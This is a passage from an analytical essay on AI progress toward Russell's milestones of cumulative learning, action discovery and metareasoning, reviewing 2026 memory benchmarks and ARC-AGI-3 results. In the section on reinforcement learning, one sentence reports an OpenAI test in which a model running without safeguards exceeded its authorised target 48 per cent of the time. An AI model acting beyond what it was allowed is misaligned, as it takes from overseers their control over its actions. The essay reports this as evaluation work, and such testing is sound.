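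Later training matters more for expert questions. Scale AI observed that models that reason before answering tended to do better on Humanity's Last Exam than those that don't. Within weeks of the exam's launch, deep research nearly tripled the best score, using a newer reasoning model that could look things up. Neither comparison holds pretraining fixed, so they don't show exactly how much the extra training contributed. That training may also have worked largely by drawing out knowledge already stored during pretraining, since reasoning alone can't identify Jason's great-grandfather if the model has no information about the family.

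Scaling in the strict sense, meaning more pretraining, got language models to understand everyday text fluently and mostly accurately. Answering difficult questions well also required reinforcement learning and run-time computation, which count as scaling only in the broader sense. Martin was right that scaling would produce language understanding early, but the systems that now understand language best are no longer the pure text predictors he had in mind.

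## Cumulative learning

Cumulative learning depends on passing concepts on as well as forming them. The physicists in Russell's gravitational-wave example were looking for a distortion of space of about one part in 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. They relied on concepts from people who were mostly long dead and who, Russell points out, left only books and papers, not the experiences behind them. Each generation could start from the last one's conclusions. Rutherford, for example, could describe the atom as a nucleus surrounded by electrons because others had already worked out what an electron was.

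Individuals do something similar within their own lives. Someone predicting traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge will think to check the day of the week and the baseball schedule, even with no training in traffic forecasting. In 2019 Russell thought machines were "a very long way" from matching ordinary people at this, let alone the scientific community. Language models now get a vast stock of inherited concepts from pretraining, so the doubt is about how they handle something new afterwards.

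### Four places to keep a correction

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, describes learning with one formula:

(*θ*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) = *U*(*θ*<sub>*n*</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is everything the system stores outside them, *e* is the new experience and *U* is the procedure that updates the system. Developers normally freeze the weights once a model is in use, so only *s*, which includes text in the context window and written notes, can change. Fine-tuning and full training runs change *θ*.

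Suppose an AI assistant starts work in a firm's accounts department. On its first day it refunds £800 to a customer, and the manager tells it that refunds above £500 need a second person's approval.

The manager's correction first enters the context window as part of the conversation. The model's weights stay the same, but the model uses earlier tokens when it computes later ones, so the correction changes the replies that follow. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect at once and requires no further training.

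It also ends with the conversation. If the harness starts a new one the next morning, the assistant loses the correction. The firm could keep a single conversation going, but at 30,000 tokens a day it would fill a million-token window on day 34. The longest windows hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Costs also rise because every reply depends on the whole history, though providers can reuse some of the earlier computation. Many harnesses therefore compact a long history into a summary, which could easily omit the rule about refunds. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which this kind of compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the model should behave.

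A written note can last for years and costs almost nothing to store. The harness saves the rule in a file or database, and a search puts it back in the context window when a refund comes up. Some agents have this kind of memory built in. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, covers the automatic notes of Anthropic's Claude Code and the notes and reusable "skills" of another harness, Hermes.

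Notes fail when the model doesn't write them, words them badly, can't find them or relies on them after they go out of date. Say the firm lowers the limit to £200 on day 60, and the assistant writes a second note without deleting the first. On day 100 it has to refund £300. If its search returns only the old note, it will pay without asking anyone. It may still make this mistake if it finds both notes. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and concludes that models often revise their beliefs shallowly and inconsistently when they receive conflicting information.

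The firm could instead fine-tune the model on examples of refund requests with the right replies. The assistant would then tend to ask for approval without looking anything up. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which according to Transformer takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so the firm has to train another when it upgrades. Changing the limit to £200 also takes more training, because nobody can find the rule in the weights and edit it like a note. The firm should then test the model again, since its earlier safety tests covered different weights. The main danger is that new training damages what the model learned before.

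The last place is the next full training run, when the developer trains a new model on the old data and newer material. What the model learns there reaches every user, but such runs are expensive and infrequent. The refund rule will probably never be part of one, because the firm may not let the developer use its conversations, and even if it does, one sentence is easily lost among trillions of tokens. Developers can also continue training an existing model with some of the old data mixed in, as a reader of Transformer's article pointed out. That is cheaper, but it doesn't get the firm's rule into the data. A model released on day 90 might apply the latest accounting standards and still pay the £300.

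On its hundredth day, then, the assistant probably knows the refund limit only if it has an up-to-date note and finds it. A human employee might also need to look up the figure, but after a hundred days of corrections she would have a sense of which risks the firm tries to avoid. If a supplier asked for payment to a new bank account, she might guess that this needed a second approval too, even though nobody had told her. Applying past corrections to a new situation in this way is closer to what Russell meant by cumulative learning.

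### Catastrophic forgetting

A firm that fine-tuned its assistant every night would run into catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier abilities. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks.

Suppose a network with two inputs and two weights outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. It has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and both its weights are 1. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the error and stays at 1, while the first rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but the old inputs give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both examples, but training didn't find them because the old example was no longer in the data.

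The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the tiny network, training on both examples leads to 3 and −1. Researchers identified the problem in 1989. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts that by 2017 they had also tried limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks and adding new parts to the network. All of these methods help, but each has a drawback. Replay requires the old data, which a firm that rents a model doesn't have. Protecting old weights limits how much the network can learn. Adapters preserve the original network, but they suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

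Large models still forget earlier abilities when they are trained further. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports this in twenty recent models and proposes a training method said to preserve up to 94.2 per cent of earlier abilities. That figure is a best case and applies only to models with public weights. If every round of training preserved 94.2 per cent of the model's earlier abilities, only 55 per cent of the original abilities would remain after ten rounds.

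Some researchers are trying to change the network itself. The brain seems to avoid the problem partly by dividing the work, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the neocortex changing slowly. Google's Titans design similarly combines a large network that stays frozen with a small memory network that updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning design has some layers that change faster than others. HOPE, a model built on it, beat standard designs on several tests, but it has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

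### Experiments on learning from experience

An agent may do well on the last task in a series because it learned from the earlier ones, or because it was good at such tasks all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every task. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

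A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

One of the six series consists of 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The labels are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of that knowledge wrong.

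The table shows average gains across the six series for several ways of storing experience, with the average cost of a run.

| Model | Where the experience goes | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model's own notes | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, an automatic memory database | 20.2 | 18.3 |
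| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a regularly updated "playbook" | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model's own notes | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole history works better than special memory systems. This was true for most of the systems they tested, but Mem0 matched the full history's gain at the same cost. The systems also tended to keep early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The best gain was about a quarter, which is better than it sounds because no system could reach the maximum from the first question, before it had any experience to use.

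The gains were also very uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history clearly improved at forecasting sales and at monitoring radio signals, where it had to remember transmitters that had temporarily gone silent. It improved very little at poker, at working on a codebase and at drawing conclusions from a series of disease studies. Experts had judged that the disease studies contained a learnable pattern, but the models seemed to follow coincidental correlations instead. Finding what several confusing studies have in common requires forming a new concept, which is the harder half of Russell's milestone, while tracking silent transmitters mainly requires retaining information.

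Keeping everything in context was practical because each series had at most a few dozen tasks, or 90 short ones for the radio signals. It wouldn't work over years. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which tests whether memory systems can turn web agents into "knowledgeable colleagues", uses histories of up to 115 million tokens, more than fifty times the largest context windows. Histories that long have to be stored outside the context window, and a memory system that works for one purpose may fail at another. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems designed to remember facts from chats transfer poorly to coding and web browsing.

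Tablan and colleagues ran an experiment much like the example of the corrected assistant. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks in conversation with simulated customers and could search about 700 policy documents. Each agent tried every task four times. After each attempt, an agent with memory wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. In one condition the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct series of actions after a failure.

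When Mistral Large, a model with public weights, was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. With corrections, it rose to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 25 to 40 per cent. When Mistral Large used the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, its success rate rose by 22 percentage points, so a firm that changed models might keep much of what its assistant had learned. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, but they have released their data, and all but one of the tasks are scored automatically, with no room for judgement.

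These results are strong evidence that notes can help an agent when it repeats a task. They are weaker evidence of cumulative learning, because the later attempts were at the same tasks. Even on repeated tasks, the notes often failed. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, corrections helped it solve 22. It failed the other 62 on every attempt, even though it received the right actions after each failure.

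*Continual Learning Exam* is designed to test whether agents can use earlier lessons in new work. Professionals from various fields wrote 120 series of five assignments each. In one series, an engineer's assistant works out which fixes a computer chip needs, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes to customers about the remaining defects. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of 17 combinations of model and harness. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the series.

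The low completion rate may not be due to poor memory. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment would complete all five assignments in only 24 per cent of series (0.75<sup>5</sup>), even if it forgot nothing. Later assignments also have more requirements, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. The exam's designers acknowledge that measuring the effect of memory would require repeating the test with agents whose notes are wiped before each series. The results do suggest that the harness matters a good deal. With the same six models, Hermes passed an average of 28.2 per cent of assignments and a rival harness, OpenClaw, 16.8 per cent, though differences other than memory may explain the gap.

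### Whether the gap matters

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this gap is a serious barrier. He rejects the claim that, even if AI progress stopped, existing models would transform the economy more than the internet did. He thinks large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because models lack basic abilities, which makes it hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers are too cautious. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him calling the lack of continual learning "a huge bottleneck".

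Patel argues that a human worker becomes useful by learning on the job, and that an assistant that is as capable on its last day as on its first can't do the same. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, saying that "all learning is continual" and that the field is strange for needing a special term for it.

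People who are less worried than Patel agree that the gap is important but expect it to close. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context windows, and mainly lack a way to move knowledge from one to the other. If researchers find one soon, AGI could arrive earlier than people expect.

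Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks no special solution is necessary because he expects continued scaling alone to give results "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Mowshowitz argues that models at roughly their current level would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually. This applies Martin's position to one milestone, and Patel's essay contradicts it. Mowshowitz adds in his reply that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done. The human does the learning and stores the result in instructions or software, which the model can use from then on.

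The 2026 experiments support Lambert and Mowshowitz when the lesson is a fact or a rule that fits in a sentence. Notes have an advantage over human memory here because every copy of the assistant can read the same file. One correction could reach a thousand copies by the next day, whereas a thousand employees would each have to be told. Frequent retraining also covers public knowledge, such as how to use a popular new software library.

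Patel's case is stronger for work that depends on judgement built up over months. The poor results on the disease studies fit his view, though they come from one set of tasks and from models that developers have since replaced. His broader claim about companies is harder to test, because adoption also depends on costs, regulation and habit. So the gap in cumulative learning seems more likely to limit AI in long-term roles than to prevent it from having large effects. The gap matters more for AGI, which would have to fill those roles too. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 earns almost no credit.

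In a 2025 essay on OpenAI's o3 in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described learning "on the fly" as "an open research problem". They imagined one user patiently guiding a model through a task with a software library newer than its training data. Because the experience doesn't change the model's weights, the next user has to give the same help again. The example is now partly out of date, since a shared store of notes, like the one in Tablan and colleagues' system, can pass the first user's help on to the second. But the general problem remains open. Asawa and colleagues also call continual learning an open problem, and the 17 agents that *Continual Learning Exam* tested in October 2026 had frozen weights. Douglas's prediction hasn't come true so far.

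### How much came from scaling

GPT-3 showed that pretraining alone could produce in-context learning. This was an advance towards Russell's milestone, since the model could use what it had learned earlier in a conversation, but it retained none of it afterwards.

Scaling in the broader sense, including more reinforcement learning and run-time computation, could help models write better notes and use them more sensibly. But more capable models don't automatically learn more from experience. When Asawa and colleagues kept the full history in context, the cheaper model from the same developer gained more in both available comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent against 19.5 for Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 against 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the second difference exceeds the margin of error. Much of the ability to remember also comes from the harness.

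Learning that changes the weights without damaging them seems to require a new method. Titans and Nested Learning are candidates, but nobody has published evidence that either works at the size of a leading model. The milestone therefore hasn't been reached even in the loosest sense, which requires developers to have scaled up an invention. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, expects a major change in algorithms and has guessed that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away. Liu thinks more is missing. He says a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself which problem it is trying to solve.

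Machines may still get further with notes than this suggests. Scientists passed on their knowledge in writing, and an agent can likewise build on findings it has written down. Tablan and colleagues' memory system already combines groups of related notes into more general ones, a simple form of concept-building. But reading Einstein's papers also changes how a physicist thinks about every later problem, whereas a model with frozen weights has to find the relevant note each time. *Continual Learning Exam* divides continual learning into five levels. It places current agents at the first, where fixed rules determine what is kept, with signs of the second, where the agent decides for itself. At the fourth level, an agent designs its own investigations and reuses the verified results, as the physicists in Russell's example did.

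## Discovering new sets of actions

An agent that designs its own investigations needs useful actions to choose from, such as running a control experiment, as well as good notes. Russell called the discovery of actions the most important step towards human-level AI, and in 2020 Martin saw no progress on it in GPT-3. Agents can now program new actions for themselves and work out the controls of unfamiliar games, but they still depend on ready-made routines to move a robot's limbs.

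### Why long plans need large units

An agent with ten choices at each of 1,000 steps has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible plans, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). If the agent instead divides the task into ten stages and already knows ten routines for each, it has 10<sup>10</sup> plans. A computer that checks a billion plans a second could check them all in ten seconds.

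The routines rule out nearly every plan, possibly including the best one. A traveller who thinks only of trains and flights won't consider a lift from a neighbour who is driving the same way. But a plan made of sensible routines is usually good enough.

Discovering the routines is the hard part. Each stage of 100 steps has 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, and the agent needs to find ten worth keeping. Random trial and error would take too long, since an agent picking among ten actions needs about 10<sup>20</sup> attempts on average to find the only rewarded sequence of 20 steps. Planning is much easier once people have described the available actions. Russell notes that special-purpose programs can construct large, provably correct plans for logistics, construction and manufacturing.

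### The options framework

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh precisely defined such routines, which they called options. An option has three parts, (*I*, *π*, *β*). The initiation set *I* contains the situations in which the option can start. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the termination condition *β* gives the probability that the option ends in each situation. For a cleaning robot, the option "leave the kitchen" can start anywhere in the kitchen, moves the robot towards the door, and ends when it reaches the doorway. A single movement also counts as an option that ends after one step, so the robot can mix large and small actions in the same plan.

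The value of choosing option *o* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*k*</sub> + *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>*V*(*s*′)].

Here *k* is the number of steps the option lasts, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*k*</sub> are the rewards along the way, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing from *s*′, the situation where the option ends. The discount *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible outcomes. The formula lets an agent compare routines of different lengths without considering each movement inside them.

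Using options also speeds up learning. Say the robot's only reward comes from reaching a charger 100 steps away. In the simplest learning methods, each trip passes information about the reward back by one step, so it takes about 100 trips to reach the starting point. With options that last 25 steps, it takes about four trips.

If somebody has chosen a goal for an option, such as reaching the doorway, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn the movements that achieve it. A program that has to choose its own goals can look for bottlenecks, which are situations that successful journeys often pass through. In a house these tend to be doorways. This works on a grid of a few hundred squares, where the program can visit each square many times and count how often successful journeys pass through it. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it must first learn which images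 show the same place.

Later methods used the reward for the main task to learn both the routines and when each should end. But the routines often shrank to single steps, or one of them performed the whole task. A reward for one task does little to encourage routines that would also be useful for others. So for a long time, learned routines worked mainly in small settings, or where engineers had chosen the goals.

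### The dispute over tree search

When Kokotajlo suggested combining a language model with tree search, he was thinking of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero's search relies on a network that estimates the chance of winning from each position. Kokotajlo expected a much larger successor to GPT-3 to be "probably pretty agentic" if it had a similar search.

Martin replied that Go is unusually well suited to tree search because its moves are few and discrete. Real situations have continuous ranges of action, such as how much to offer in a negotiation, and the set of available actions keeps changing in ways the planner can't foresee. A system that acts by writing might have to look ahead through millions of exchanges to pursue a goal decades away. He thought solving this would be at least as hard as building the language model. But he allowed that search might produce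 purposeful behaviour in a restricted setting involving text, perhaps persuasion.

In most of the agents developers later built, the language model chooses each action directly, without a separate program searching through a tree of possible actions. A changing set of actions causes little trouble, because a new button on a web page becomes part of the model's input. The model also doesn't need to consider every possible action, because it has learned from text what people usually do next and gives most of the probability to a few sensible choices.

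Martin was therefore right that AlphaZero's method wouldn't easily extend to the world at large. But he was wrong to think that a language model's intelligence would be little use for acting without a separate breakthrough. Kokotajlo's other suggestion, retraining the predictor as an agent, came closer to what happened, although it took more reinforcement learning than "fairly easily" suggests.

Text also supplies much of the hierarchy of actions that Russell wanted machines to discover. People write about booking a flight, for example, and describe logging in and choosing a seat as steps in it. A model trained on enough of this text starts with many high-level actions that people have already found.

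### How agents gain actions

The simplest way to give an agent a new action is to add a tool, though in that case a person, rather than the agent, has discovered the action. The harness puts a description of the tool in the model's context window, including its name, what it does and what information it needs. To use a currency converter, for example, the model writes the tool's name, an amount and two currencies, and the harness runs the converter and returns the answer.

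This help can matter a lot in robotics. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes tests in which language models controlled robots. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate network that turns high-level commands into joint movements. They could plan with routines like Russell's "stand up" without being able to reliably build those routines out of movements.

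In software, an agent can make its own tools. If it has to compare 300 spreadsheets with different date formats, it can write one program that corrects the dates and run it on each spreadsheet. The program resembles an option because it accepts certain inputs, follows a series of steps and stops when finished. *Schema* (2026) applies this approach to unknown games by having agents write programs that model how each game works.

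A harness can also save programs for later. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, had GPT-4 write a program for each new task, test it in the game and store it if it worked. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a routine for making a tool could include a routine for collecting wood. This builds a hierarchy one level at a time, though the problems with stored notes that limit cumulative learning can also affect stored programs.

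Reinforcement learning stores routines in the weights instead. If a coding agent succeeds more often when it reproduces a fault before trying to fix it, training will make that sequence more likely, even if no developer thought of rewarding it. Of these methods, this is the closest to Russell's robot discovering that standing up is useful. Developers still choose the tasks and rewards, and an agent may discover actions they don't want. In one of OpenAI's tests, models face a task that is difficult or impossible within the limits they are given. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

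### Recombining actions and discovering them

Every new action is made of old ones. Standing up is a series of joint movements, and a program is a series of existing instructions. Whether an agent has discovered an action therefore depends on whether the agent itself noticed that a sequence was worth treating as a unit and can then use that unit in its plans, not on whether the parts are new.

An agent that books a trip by calling a flight search, a calendar and a payment service is recombining actions that people designed. An agent discovers a new action when it identifies a useful intermediate result for itself, works out how to achieve it, and afterwards treats the whole procedure as one step. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary work, because the model may have read about the procedure during pretraining. A good test therefore needs tasks that have no written procedure.

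### The design of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of this kind, made up of 135 simple video games without instructions. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, launched the series in 2019 with static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The foundation published 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 for testing commercial models and reserves another 55 for its competition.

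Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the available actions may include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The grid could show 16<sup>4096</sup>, or about 10<sup>4932</sup>, different pictures. By comparison, Russell notes that decision algorithms from economics and operations research typically handle at most a million states.

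The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, collide and fall. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

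Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before. Many games had six or more successful players. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

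The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, an AI that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent.

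Squaring the ratio penalises brute force, which can make a lot of progress in a small game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that organisers allowed up to 96,000 steps per game in a 2025 preview. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system in that preview was a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58 per cent.

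### From 0.5 per cent to 81 per cent

No leading language model reached 1 per cent when the full ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37 per cent. The baseline at that time was the second-best of ten human players. Under a revised rule that uses a more typical player as the baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent.

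Later that spring, the foundation studied 160 runs by two newer models to find out what was going wrong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game where the player must copy a picture by dipping a container in paint. By its fourth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. But it never discovered the larger action that these smaller ones make up, which is to line up the container and then dip it.

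The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 suspected that a game about combining keys was *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The models had learned routines from text and applied them where they didn't fit.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent under one with OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores the foundation released in December.

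| Results from 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

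GPT-6 Astra's notes show that it named operations that each took one or more clicks and planned with those names, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do. In one game it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

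In another experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a path, then one for the combat rules and another to predict the patrols. The game was suited to search, and Astra wrote its own search algorithms, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined people building a search around the language model.

### One model under two harnesses

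The standard harness gives a model very little help. Its five short sentences of instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. The harness doesn't keep the model's hidden reasoning, so if the model works out what a key does but doesn't write this in its reply, it has to work it out again. OpenAI's settings preserve the hidden reasoning between turns and summarize long histories.

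These settings had already made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the overall score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title may refer to a different set of games.

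For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent under OpenAI's settings with reasoning effort set to none. With maximum effort under the standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent. TNW also criticises press reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because those scores came from different harnesses. Under the same harness, the scores were 62.7 and 7.8.

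ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so OpenAI's settings are arguably closer to the conditions people had. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for this test. The higher score is better evidence that Astra can discover how to act in these games, because the lower one also measures how well it decides what to write down.

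### Objections to ARC-AGI-3 as a test of general ability

Developers may have trained their models for this kind of game. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after the format became public, and it hasn't explained the model's gain. The Decoder cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. Opus 5 did very well on a puzzle with common rules, but worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove it. The private ARC games are deliberately different from the public ones, which prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar games.

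*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to be suspicious of the earlier tests in the series. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although its instructions didn't mention them. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC material.

Low scores are also open to doubt, because poor vision may have caused them. A side experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026) used text versions of five public ARC games, made to follow the originals' logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 0.4 per cent on the official test, completed every level of all five. The foundation denies that perception was the main obstacle. It found that Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game when researchers gave it a harness with a handmade strategy, but the same harness didn't help on another game. Neither result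 is decisive, because the text versions weren't exact copies and a handmade strategy might also make up for weak spatial reasoning. If vision was a large part of the problem, models may have been better at discovering actions in March than their scores suggested, and some of the later improvement may have been in perception.

The score also counts only moves, so it leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The model's high cost limits where anyone would pay for its discoveries, though it doesn't make them less real.

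The games are also much simpler than the situations Martin had in mind. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each game has a definite way to win. A player has to learn what a few controls do, but the controls don't change. Martin's objection was about continuous and shifting sets of actions, and he had already exempted restricted settings. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

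Success in the games hasn't led to dependable performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. This failure doesn't show that the models can't discover actions, because real jobs also require knowledge, reliability and judgement.

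### A combination of existing ideas

More pretraining alone didn't reach this milestone. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that don't reason at run time still did badly in March 2026, even on the 2019 puzzles. The rise from 0.5 to 81 per cent under a minimal harness came from changes to the models, probably including a lot of reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that training was on similar games. The rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came from giving the same model better external memory.

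Russell thought the advance might come from someone combining existing ideas in the right way, and that is roughly what happened in software. Language models supplied routines that people had written about, reinforcement learning added others, and agents that could write programs built more as they needed them. None of this required the machine to learn options in the 1999 sense. The best agents now discover useful high-level actions for themselves in closed games and in programming, so Martin's expectation that this would take a separate breakthrough looks wrong for those settings.

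This conclusion doesn't cover robots, where language models still need a controller built by someone else, or work where nobody has defined success. Chollet's foundation is turning to part of this remaining problem with ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

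## Managing its own mental activity

An agent with a good set of actions still has to decide what to think about before it acts, and when to stop thinking. Russell has studied this problem, called metareasoning, since the 1980s, when he worked on it with Eric Wefald. In 2020, Martin saw no progress on metareasoning in GPT-3 and thought long-term planning depended on it. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, now manage their thinking fairly well within a single problem with a checkable answer. They do much worse when they have to divide their effort among several problems or run a project for days.

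### The value of a computation

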